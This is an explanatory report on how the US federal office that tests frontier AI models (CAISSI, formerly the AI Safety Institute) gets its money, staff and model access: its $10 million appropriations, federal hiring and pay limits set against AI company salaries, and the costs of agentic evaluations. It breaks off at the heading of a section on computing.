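# Money, staff and hiring for US civilian oversight of frontier AI

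## The federal center that tests frontier AI, and how it gets money and people

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the main civilian office in the United States government that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Department of Commerce. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They look mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as helping with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. In November 2026, the Associated Press put the small office's allocation at $10 million a year in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The center had no permanent leader at the time, and the head of NIST was also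 its acting director.

### Three names since 2023

The center began under President Joe Biden. On October 30, 2023, he signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose first principle called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, its aim was to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. In August 2024, AISI signed its first testing agreements, with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

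President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute remained because the Commerce Department had created it by its own administrative decision. But this also means that a later commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and redirected the AI Safety Institute, announcing it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late May, Axios had reported a different planned name and a draft press release that left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). At an awards ceremony a week before the announcement, Lutnick said companies would have a place to go to ask whether someone had checked a model, and "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's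 *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

How much changed in substance is debatable. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who works on AI legislation, said in January 2026 that the office had had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. The testing continued, but Lutnick's department dropped "safety" from the name and added a task that Biden's officials probably would not have written, which was to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

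The center's third name came from a change in vocabulary across the executive branch. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention the center, and for now it gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that federal law gives "artificial intelligence". The center had its new name by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it.

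### What the center does, and what it cannot demand

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks. Those that can be compared with the 2025 announcement match it closely, except for the new terms.

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
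- Assess the capabilities of American and rival systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws and foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or get into a system.
- Coordinate testing with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.
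- Represent American interests abroad on regulation and standards.

The center is a small office, but it has done a wide range of work. In 2026 it assessed two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) also reports an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

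The center can test a Chinese model without permission if its developer has published it for download, but it needs agreements with developers to test unreleased American models. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These let government staff examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

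Developers also frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model always refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it is unable to help or only declining. With the safeguards off, they can measure its ability.

AI developers take part in the center's tests voluntarily and negotiate the terms. The center cannot order a company to submit a model, fine one that declines, or block a release after a bad result. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars, publish the data and set national standards that carmakers must meet.

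### Four parts of state capacity

State capacity is political scientists' term for a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. Tax collection is the classic example. A legislature can vote for any tax, but the revenue depends on officials, records and enforcement powers. For an office that tests AI, this ability has four parts.

Money pays for salaries, computing and outside contracts. The people needed are staff who can design and run tests and recognize when a result is misleading. Access to information means access to the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off, and to what the developer knows about its training and earlier test results. Authority is the legal power to require that access or to act on the test results.

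Money, staff, legal authority and access to models are separate needs, and meeting one can leave another unmet. Doubling the center's budget would not give it access to a model that a company had decided to keep to itself. A law requiring every developer to hand over its models would do little for an office with nobody free to test them. More money does not reliably bring more staff either, because federal hiring rules limit how fast a manager can fill a job and what she can pay. Still, one can sometimes make up for the lack of another. The center has obtained access without authority by being useful to companies, or at least by not threatening them. It is much less certain that such access would survive a serious disagreement about a release.

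### How the money reaches the center

A federal office can spend only what Congress has provided, and the figures reported in the press come from different stages of the budget process. The fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026.

The process starts with the President's budget request. Agencies draft their plans, the White House budget office revises them, and the President sends Congress a proposal, which is due by law in early February but is often late. The request shows what the administration wants but provides no money, and Congress regularly approves more or less than the President requested.

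An authorizing law sets up a program, defines its duties and may state a funding level, but it doesn't provide any money, so Congress can authorize $50 million for an office and then give it nothing. The center had no authorizing law of its own in January 2026, when MeriTalk reported that Obernolte was preparing one. It operates under NIST's general powers, which include a 2020 mandate to support voluntary AI standards.

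The center's money comes from an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend in a given fiscal year. Congress divides this spending among twelve bills, and NIST's share is in the one for commerce, justice and science. The House and Senate committees each write a version, so a "House figure" and a "Senate figure" may circulate for months before a single law replaces both. That law gives NIST a large sum for its research and services as a whole, and a small part of it funds the center.

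The center's small share is given in the explanatory statement, where the committees' leaders set out how an agency should divide the larger sum. The statement has given the center "up to $10 million". Both the "up to" and the dollar figure guarantee less than they seem to.

Suppose Congress appropriates $1 billion for NIST's research account, and the statement allots "up to $10 million" of it to the center. NIST's managers could spend $6 million on the center and the other $4 million on materials research. This would be lawful and consistent with the statement, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. If the committees had written "not less than $10 million", spending only $6 million on the center would go against their instructions, but it would still be lawful unless Congress also put the minimum in the act.

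In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Indian Health Service could close a program for disabled children, even though congressional committees had repeatedly discussed the program in their reports. Congress had appropriated a lump sum and had never required by law that any of it go to the program. Agencies usually follow explanatory statements even though they aren't legally binding, because the same committees write the next year's bill. The $10 million is therefore a fairly good guide to what the center can expect, but the center isn't legally entitled to it.

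Congress often fails to pass a spending bill by October 1. It then tends to pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's funding level, and usually bars them from starting new programs. This is a nuisance for a long-established laboratory but a bigger problem for a young office with a growing workload, because managers are reluctant to offer permanent jobs in December without knowing their budget for March. If Congress passes neither kind of law, most of the affected work stops, as it did for 43 days from October 1, 2025.

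An executive order can give the center more work but cannot increase the money Congress has provided. Trump's September 2026 order includes the standard clause that agencies will implement it "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### How the center is staffed

Budget documents count labor in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working year, or about 2,080 hours. Ten people who join on July 1 add only about two and a half FTEs to a fiscal year that ends in September, so an office's FTE figure for the year can be lower than its current headcount after recent hiring, or higher after departures.

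Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), a pay scale of fifteen grades with ten steps in each. A new graduate might start at GS-7, and senior specialists reach the top grade, GS-15. NIST groups many of its staff into broader pay bands tied to the same scale.

Federal agencies usually hire through the competitive service. The agency advertises the job, specialists in its personnel office rate the applicants, veterans receive preference, and the manager chooses from the resulting list. These rules exist to prevent patronage, but they make hiring slow. Jobs in the excepted service, such as those for government lawyers, bypass the standard process. Agencies can also use faster routes to hire people with scarce skills. One is direct-hire authority, which lets an agency fill a job without the usual ranking of applicants and veterans' preference. In June 2026 Trump told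 the government's personnel office to widen one of these routes for cybersecurity specialists, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026).

New employees, however they were hired, serve a probationary period during which the agency can dismiss them more easily than other staff. It usually lasts one year, or two in parts of the excepted service. Employees who move to a new post may have to serve another. If an office has just hired most of its staff, most of them therefore have less job protection.

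A federal office can also use people it does not employ, including staff lent by other agencies. Under a 1970 law, universities, nonprofits and state governments can send assignees for up to two years, extendable to four, and the assignees can return to their old jobs afterward. Private companies cannot use this arrangement, so an engineer at an AI developer would normally have to resign first, and conflict-of-interest rules might require her to give up her shares. Contractors can build software or run tests, but they may not make decisions legally reserved for officials. The FTE count leaves out contractors and many assignees, so estimates of the center's size can differ considerably depending on whom they include.

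### The other civilian bodies

Several other agencies have some of the capacity that the center lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips and can penalize companies that break its rules. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly to the government on their training and safety tests. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the Biden order on which the rule was based.

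The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks, power grids and water systems. It can issue binding instructions to civilian agencies, but not to AI developers. CISA is far larger than the center. On November 12, 2026, Senate appropriators proposed giving it about $2.68 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That amount is not yet an appropriation.

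The Department of Energy brings national laboratories, supercomputers and people cleared to handle nuclear secrets. The center needs those people when the correct answer to a test question is classified. They can join its work through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts the center convenes from across the government. A separate August 2026 agreement between the department and NIST covers the use of AI in scientific research and does not add to model testing.

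An executive order of June 2, 2026 put some of these bodies, along with the Treasury and the military, into a common framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. NIST only consults on the design of the classified benchmarks, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Companies can still decline to take part, because the order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

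## The center's $10 million appropriation, 2024 to 2027

The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024, when the AI Safety Institute was in its first months, to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, the models it tests became far more capable. President Trump asked Congress to raise the appropriation to $27 million for fiscal 2027. In early December 2026, two months into that fiscal year, the center was still working under a stopgap funding law.

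The table keeps apart what the President requested, what each chamber proposed and what became law.

| Fiscal year | Stage | The center | NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $10 million | – |
| 2025 | Enacted, as a year-long stopgap | $10 million | $1,157.0 million |
| 2026 | President's request | – | $325 million less than in 2025 |
| 2026 | House subcommittee's bill | – | $1.28 billion |
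| 2026 | Senate bill | – | $1.605 billion |
| 2026 | Enacted January 23, 2026 | up to $10 million | $1,847.1 million |
| 2027 | President's request | $27 million | $853.9 million |
| 2027 | House committee's bill, May 13, 2026 | no figure in the summaries | $1,299.8 million |
| 2027 | Senate committee's draft, November 12, 2026 | no figure in the summary | $1.1 billion |
| 2027 | In force in early December 2026 | stopgap, mostly at the 2026 level | stopgap, mostly at the 2026 level |

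### Three years at the same figure

For fiscal 2025, Congress passed none of the twelve spending bills and kept every agency on a continuing resolution all year (SpacePolicyOnline, *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next*, 2026). The center's second $10 million was therefore mostly the 2024 amount carried over, and lawmakers did not have to consider whether it still suited the center's work.

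Congress made a new funding decision for fiscal 2026. The administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million, but the House subcommittee instead added nearly $123 million, MeriTalk reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Senate Bill Summary* lists an even higher amount for the agency. Trump signed the compromise on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By then, almost four months of the fiscal year had passed, including the 43-day shutdown.

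That law raised NIST's total funding by about 60 percent, but hardly any of the increase went to the agency's own work. Members of Congress had reserved $663.2 million for particular outside projects, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by the agency's budget and planning directors. Without those projects, the total was $1,183.9 million, about 2 percent more than in 2025. Funding for the laboratory programs, the part of the budget that includes the center, fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

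The explanatory statement for 2026 gives a minimum for NIST's AI spending but only a maximum for the center's share. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, appropriators wanted NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" through the center. If NIST spent only $6 million on the center, it could still follow the statement by spending at least $49 million on its other AI work.

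Along with the money, lawmakers told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities as well as foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. The same deal bars agencies from cutting more than 5 percent of a program's staff or funding without congressional approval. That rule is probably of limited help to an office whose allotment is a ceiling, because the baseline for measuring a cut is unclear.

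NIST had committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million AI appropriation for 2025 to salaries, contracts and other spending, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It planned to commit about $70 million in 2026, roughly $14 million more than that year's appropriation. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and the center's own share could look different. But they suggest that money was not the only constraint in 2025, since delays in hiring or contracting can leave even a small budget unspent.

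### Why some sources say $15 million

Some published estimates put the center's budget at $15 million because they include a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that the center borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology, and spread it over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding half of the loan to a year's $10 million appropriation gives $15 million.

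The loan's purpose was narrower than the center's current one. The center's managers obtained it before Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025 and before the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, which gave the center much of its present work. The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice, with the aim of "secure and effective adoption of AI across the federal government". IFP counts the loan because this work overlaps with the later assignments. That is reasonable for model testing, but less so for judging how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, for example.

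The loan is also hard to find in NIST's accounts. NIST lists a $4.3 million transfer "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This may be the first part of the loan, since it is close to half of $10 million, but the entry does not name the center. The 2026 column has no such transfer.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, while the center had about $15 million a year to spend in 2025 and 2026. The loan covered only those two years. If Congress repeats last year's appropriation and the center gets no new loan, it will have a third less in fiscal 2027 than IFP's figure for 2026, not counting any money left over.

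### The President's request for 2027

The administration proposed greatly expanding the center while making NIST as a whole much smaller. NIST's submission to Congress lists an "existing base of $11 million" for the center, which is $1 million above the ceiling in the 2026 statement, and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal instead described an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The request for all of NIST's AI work is $73 million, which is $17 million above the 2026 appropriation, or $16 million above it after adjusting for inflation.

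NIST divides the increase into two parts.

- About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, to find their capabilities, their vulnerabilities and any threat to national security.
- About $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

Almost a third of the new money would therefore go to a purpose that includes a political judgment about what models should express. How much of that third would fund security testing depends on how officials interpret that phrase.

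The request would add 34 positions, most of them for research scientists, engineers and evaluation specialists, and two for senior experts in offensive hacking. NIST expects these to provide only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, because it assumes the positions will be vacant a quarter of the time during recruitment. Pay and benefits for the new staff come to about $5.1 million. The other $11 million includes $3 million for research contracts, $2.1 million for services from outside the government, $1.9 million for communications and utilities, and $1.8 million for equipment.

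In return, NIST promises to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of the four it would otherwise produce, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. Published reports are an odd measure of the center's output, because some of its tests are on unreleased models and the results can stay confidential. If the center doubled the number of these tests but published nothing, it would fail by this measure.

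AI is the only NIST program for which the request proposes an increase. NIST's total funding would fall from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of that drop comes from ending the outside projects, which Congress funds one year at a time anyway. Excluding those projects, NIST's funding would still fall by about 28 percent. The administration would end federal support for a network of centers that advise small manufacturers ($175 million), and cut $52.9 million from basic measurement science, $29.5 million from quantum research and $20.4 million from biotechnology.

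The center depends on the rest of NIST for its buildings, contracts, personnel office and computer security, and sometimes for scientific expertise. It could have trouble spending $27 million well if NIST had fewer administrators to process its hires and purchases, or if those administrators were busier. The increase would also put the center in competition with laboratories that have had supporters in industry and Congress for decades.

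IFP instead objects that officials drew up the request too early, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models were much better than earlier ones at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in the summer of 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not name a figure. The lawmakers who want to write the center into law have suggested authorizing sums both below and far above $27 million.

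### The House and Senate bills

In April 2026 a group of House members asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The committee approved its fiscal 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

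The House committee reversed a little under half of the proposed cut to NIST as a whole and restored the $175 million for manufacturers. The laboratories would get $725 million, which is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the President requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. Neither that summary nor the breakdown by Gates and Szakal has a separate figure for the center. But if the center is to get its extra $16 million, quantum research, biotechnology and the other laboratory programs must together be cut by at least as much as the President proposed, because the laboratory total is slightly below his request.

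The Senate Appropriations Committee followed on November 12, 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, when it released the text of its bill for commerce, justice and science (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The text was a draft for the committee's own use "in preparation for markup", the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The summary from the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and does not mention the center. The House total for NIST is $1.3 billion, but that includes $274.6 million for outside projects, without which it is $1,025.2 million.

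Both chambers therefore want a larger NIST than Trump does, and neither has endorsed or rejected $27 million in its summaries. The summaries are a poor guide for an office this small, because its figure comes from the explanatory statement.

### The December deadline

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a draft stopgap bill, is dated August 2, 2026. Senate appropriators evidently already doubted that Congress would finish its regular bills by October 1. The stopgap law for fiscal 2027 was due to expire on December 11, and NIST was still operating under it on December 4.

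October 1 to December 11 is 72 days, or about a fifth of the year. If NIST spends evenly at the 2026 rate, the center has about $2 million for that time, which is enough to keep paying the existing staff but not to begin hiring for 34 new positions.

Congress must pass a full-year law or another stopgap by December 11 to avoid another shutdown. A full-year law could give the center $27 million, $10 million again, or something in between. A stopgap would continue the 2026 level for weeks or months. If stopgaps covered the entire year, as they did in 2025, the center would have about $10 million for a fourth year.

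If Congress gave the center the full $27 million at the end of January 2027, only eight months of the fiscal year would remain, and anyone hired in that time would draw less than a full year's pay. The center would have to spend much of the first year's increase on contracts and equipment, or hold it until 2028 if the law allowed.

### What $10 million pays for

IFP estimates that one technical employee costs the center about $350,000 a year, based on a salary at the top of the General Schedule plus benefits and overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with $200,000 left over. That would leave almost nothing for computing, which the center needs to run a model thousands of times on the same set of tasks, and no money for outside experts. To hire a lawyer or an office manager, the center would have to use some of the money for testers.

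In practice, a manager would have to balance staff against other spending, and setting aside $2 million for computing and contracts would reduce the number of people the center could pay to 22. With nothing set aside for computing, the $15 million available with the modernization loan would pay for 42 people, and the President's $27 million would pay for 77.

These numbers depend heavily on the cost assumed for each person. NIST's own plan for the 34 new positions implies about $203,000 in pay and benefits for each full-time equivalent. At that rate, $10 million would cover 49 people, with nothing left for equipment, building services or contracts. If the center instead spent about two-thirds of the money on things other than pay, as NIST proposes for the increase, it could afford only 15 or 16 people. IFP's 28 lies between the two and is a fair working figure for a small office that buys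 little.

None of these figures is a headcount. Another agency can lend the center an employee and keep paying the salary, and a developer might provide free use of its model for a test. Both let the center do more than its budget alone would allow, but they also make it dependent on favors from organizations with other priorities, including a company whose product it is testing.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

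Congress has spent far more on advanced technology and national security elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, received $235 million in fiscal 2026, more than 23 times the center's $10 million. For 2027 the President requested $450 million, an increase of 91.5 percent according to the Congressional Research Service. The House committee agreed to the full amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) includes $414.2 million, of which the bureau could spend $94 million with no deadline.

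The increase in the Senate draft alone, about $179 million, would pay for the center's current budget almost 18 times over.

The two offices do different jobs, so their budgets should not be equal. The bureau has to process license applications, send agents to investigate smuggling and inspect foreign buyers. It also has the legal powers that make this work worthwhile, including the power to punish violations. The center tests models for companies that volunteer. An official with another $100 million to allocate could reasonably prefer the bureau.

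Still, the comparison suggests that a general shortage of money does not explain the center's size. The same request that cut NIST's budget by hundreds of millions of dollars nearly doubled the bureau's, and appropriators in both chambers accepted most or all of that increase. Sixteen million dollars is little in a bill of about $80 billion. The lack of an authorizing law may partly explain the center's size, since it is easier to defend money for duties that Congress has written into law, as it has the bureau's.

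### NIST's buildings

NIST also has to repair its laboratories. Congress gave it $128 million in 2026 to maintain and improve its facilities, $40 million more than in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. The increase alone was four times the center's budget. The President's 2027 request would return the amount to $87.8 million, and the House committee chose the same figure.

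Most of the $87.8 million would not repair anything. Gates and Szakal put annual operating costs at $53.8 million, which leaves about $34 million for projects. They planned to spend it as follows:

- $8.6 million on automatic building controls for the Advanced Measurement Laboratory, where researchers need very stable conditions
- $7.7 million on heating, ventilation and air conditioning
- $5.5 million on emergency repairs
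- $5.5 million on elevators
- $4 million on roofs and outside walls, including waterproofing for the Radiation Physics Laboratory
- $2.6 million on life safety

The plan sets aside as much for emergencies as for elevators, which suggests that NIST expects things to break during the year.

NIST's construction and research money are in separate accounts, so building repairs do not directly reduce what the center can spend on testers. The two compete earlier, when appropriators decide how much NIST should get in total and how to divide it. A senator with a NIST laboratory in her state can see a failing building and will hear about it from the people who work there, but the center has no comparable constituency.

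Outside projects compete for construction money too. In 2026 Congress put $257.9 million of NIST's construction account into buildings for other institutions, about twice what it gave NIST for its own. It provided nothing that year for new construction or major renovation at NIST, and neither the President's request nor the House bill for 2027 includes any such funding. NIST is likely to keep repairing its old buildings, and asking Congress to fund the repairs, for as long as the center is trying to grow.

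## Comparison with the AI companies: staff, pay and computing

At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per person, the center's $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a single reorganization. Employing 150 people at IFP's rate would cost the center $52.5 million a year.

The example gives a fair idea of the difference in scale, but it exaggerates the difference in testing capacity. Reliability engineers keep a service running and privacy engineers protect customers' data, so most of the 150 probably never test a model for dangerous abilities. Counting only the people who do the same work on both sides would be better, but that is hard with public figures.

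### How many people test models

NIST reported 67 full-time equivalents for its AI work in fiscal 2025 and planned for 82 in 2026. Both figures include researchers outside the center. The center accounts for about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, and a similar share of the staff would be about 17 people.

Other evidence suggests a somewhat larger number. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, the center's British counterpart, AISI, had more than three times its staff. AISI has more than 100 technical employees, which would put the center at around 30, but the center could be larger if Transformer was comparing total staff. Thirty is still a reasonable guess for mid-2026, since it is close to what the budget can pay for. The Associated Press reported departures in November, so the number may have fallen since.

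These people cover a lot of ground. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams:

- Agent Security, which tests how attackers can hijack or mislead AI agents
- Applied Systems, which measures how AI performs in real workplaces
- Chem/Bio
- Cyber
- Frontier Assessment, which tests general abilities and works with developers before a release
- Partnerships, which manages the agreements with companies and drafts guidelines

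A staff of thirty would average five people per team, including managers. If two people left the Cyber team in the same month, the center could lose much of its ability to judge a model's hacking skills.

Counts of the companies' safety staff vary mainly with how safety work is defined. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count left out the many employees who protect OpenAI's systems from hackers or stop customers from misusing its products. A broad definition would include all 150 of Anthropic's transferred engineers, as well as everyone who already did such work there. Google DeepMind's safety staff are even harder to count, because some of the people who protect its models work elsewhere in Google.

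None of these company figures is an official headcount. Kokotajlo's is a former employee's estimate, and Anthropic's describes a transfer rather than the size of a department. They do suggest that the center may have about as many people as a company's specialist safety team, if "safety" is defined narrowly. But the company's team can also ask the engineers who trained the model why it behaves as it does, look at earlier versions, and borrow more people when a release is close.

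### Pay

The highest General Schedule salary in Washington, for grade 15 at step 10, was $195,200 in 2025 and $197,200 in 2026. NIST can pay a few senior specialists more under separate rules.

NIST wants to add 34 jobs at the center in fiscal 2027 and budgeted less than the ordinary maximum pay for all of them. Ten, including senior posts for AI researchers and evaluation scientists, would pay $169,279. Another 21 would pay $143,913, and three support jobs would pay $77,771.

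AI companies offer much more than the federal government for similar work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the manager in charge of testing its models for dangerous abilities, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary alone is 2.8 times the 2026 federal maximum. Research engineers earn less, but the salaries in Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for them commonly started at around $300,000, about twice the rate for most of NIST's new posts.

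The center could not solve this problem by matching the salaries. IFP multiplies pay by 1.8 to include benefits and overhead, and at that rate ten people earning $555,000 would cost $10 million. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because an office and a computer cost the same whatever their user earns. Federal estimates for ordinary staff are also lower than IFP's. *H.R. 9720* (2024), a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts each NIST employee needed to handle reports of AI security incidents at $250,000 a year. CBO (2024) used $270,000 for a separate bill on voluntary AI guidelines. The center could afford 37 to 40 people at those rates if it spent nothing on computing.

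Salary is only part of what an engineer would give up. AI companies also pay in equity (shares or rights to shares), which employees usually earn over several years. Someone who leaves early normally loses the part she has not yet earned, which can be worth more than her salary if the company's value is rising quickly.

An engineer who leaves an AI company for government may also have to sell the equity she has already earned to avoid a conflict of interest. This makes a short appointment particularly unattractive, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). She might have to sell shares in a company she plans to rejoin a year later, and restrictions on former officials could then limit her work there.

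Kratsios, the White House science director, also told the July 2026 House hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reported. He wants the center to recruit them for "tours of duty", or temporary government service. This might work for people who care about the mission or want to see government from the inside. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was the center's head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer reported that many people considered its technical staff among the best in Washington. So low pay doesn't keep everyone away, but it does make the center depend on people who can afford to earn less, and the center may have trouble keeping them once they have children or a mortgage.

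In autumn 2026, the lack of openings was a more immediate obstacle than pay. All six teams on NIST's careers page were marked as not hiring. Applicants would also need U.S. citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers, and would have to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. One limited route remained open, a National Academies fellowship program that accepts researchers for the Applied Systems team twice a year. Earlier, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center had invited a wide range of experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers.

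### Why tests are expensive

In many early tests of language models, the model answered each question once and a computer compared its answers with a key. Such tests are still useful and fairly cheap, but they are a poor way to find out whether a model can break into a company's network, a task that may take hundreds of steps.

To test this, evaluators put the model in a simulated network and let it work as an agent, entering a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. At each step it typically has to process the full record of its work so far, so the cost rises faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to the record, the model processes about 1,000 × n²/2 tokens over n steps. That is about 5 million tokens for 100 steps and 20 million for 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the tokens processed. Developers can reduce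 the cost by storing earlier text for reuse, but long runs remain expensive.

Evaluators also have to repeat each task, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If its true success rate is 50 percent, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 16 percentage points with ten attempts and 5 points with a hundred. Measuring rare behavior takes even more attempts. If a model does nothing dangerous in n independent attempts, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of dangerous behavior is below about 3/n, so they would need about 300 attempts without any to show that the rate is below 1 percent.

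A model's results also depend on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and organizes its work. A capable model can look harmless with poor scaffolding. IFP therefore expects the center to try several scaffolding setups before it judges what a model can do at its best.

These costs multiply. If the center tested a model on 50 hacking tasks, trying each task 20 times with each of four kinds of scaffolding, it would need 4,000 runs. At $50 per run, a hypothetical but plausible price for a long task, the tests would cost $200,000.

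In a real example, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran one model on a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős, and the runs cost slightly more, at over $220,000. This is about 2.2 percent of the center's $10 million annual appropriation, or about 63 percent of what IFP thinks a technical employee costs in a year.

In practice the center would run out of computing money much sooner. IFP budgets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, and outside contracts at another 10 percent. If the center divided $10 million in those proportions, it would have about $680,000 for computing, enough for three exercises of this size. Testing very hard mathematics is expensive, and many of the center's tests surely cost far less. But its work on hacking involves the same long runs, and it has to test several companies' models as well as Chinese ones.

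Then someone has to read the results. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that only checks whether the flight was booked correctly can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was wrong. In the example with 4,000 runs, an expert who read one record in twenty, spending an hour on each, would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. For biology or chemistry, that expert might be one of the few people with both the training and the security clearance to judge the answers.

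IFP thinks some of this work gets easier, because a finished set of tests can last many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic for frontier models. A test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them, and the center would have to write a harder one.

### Who supplies the computing

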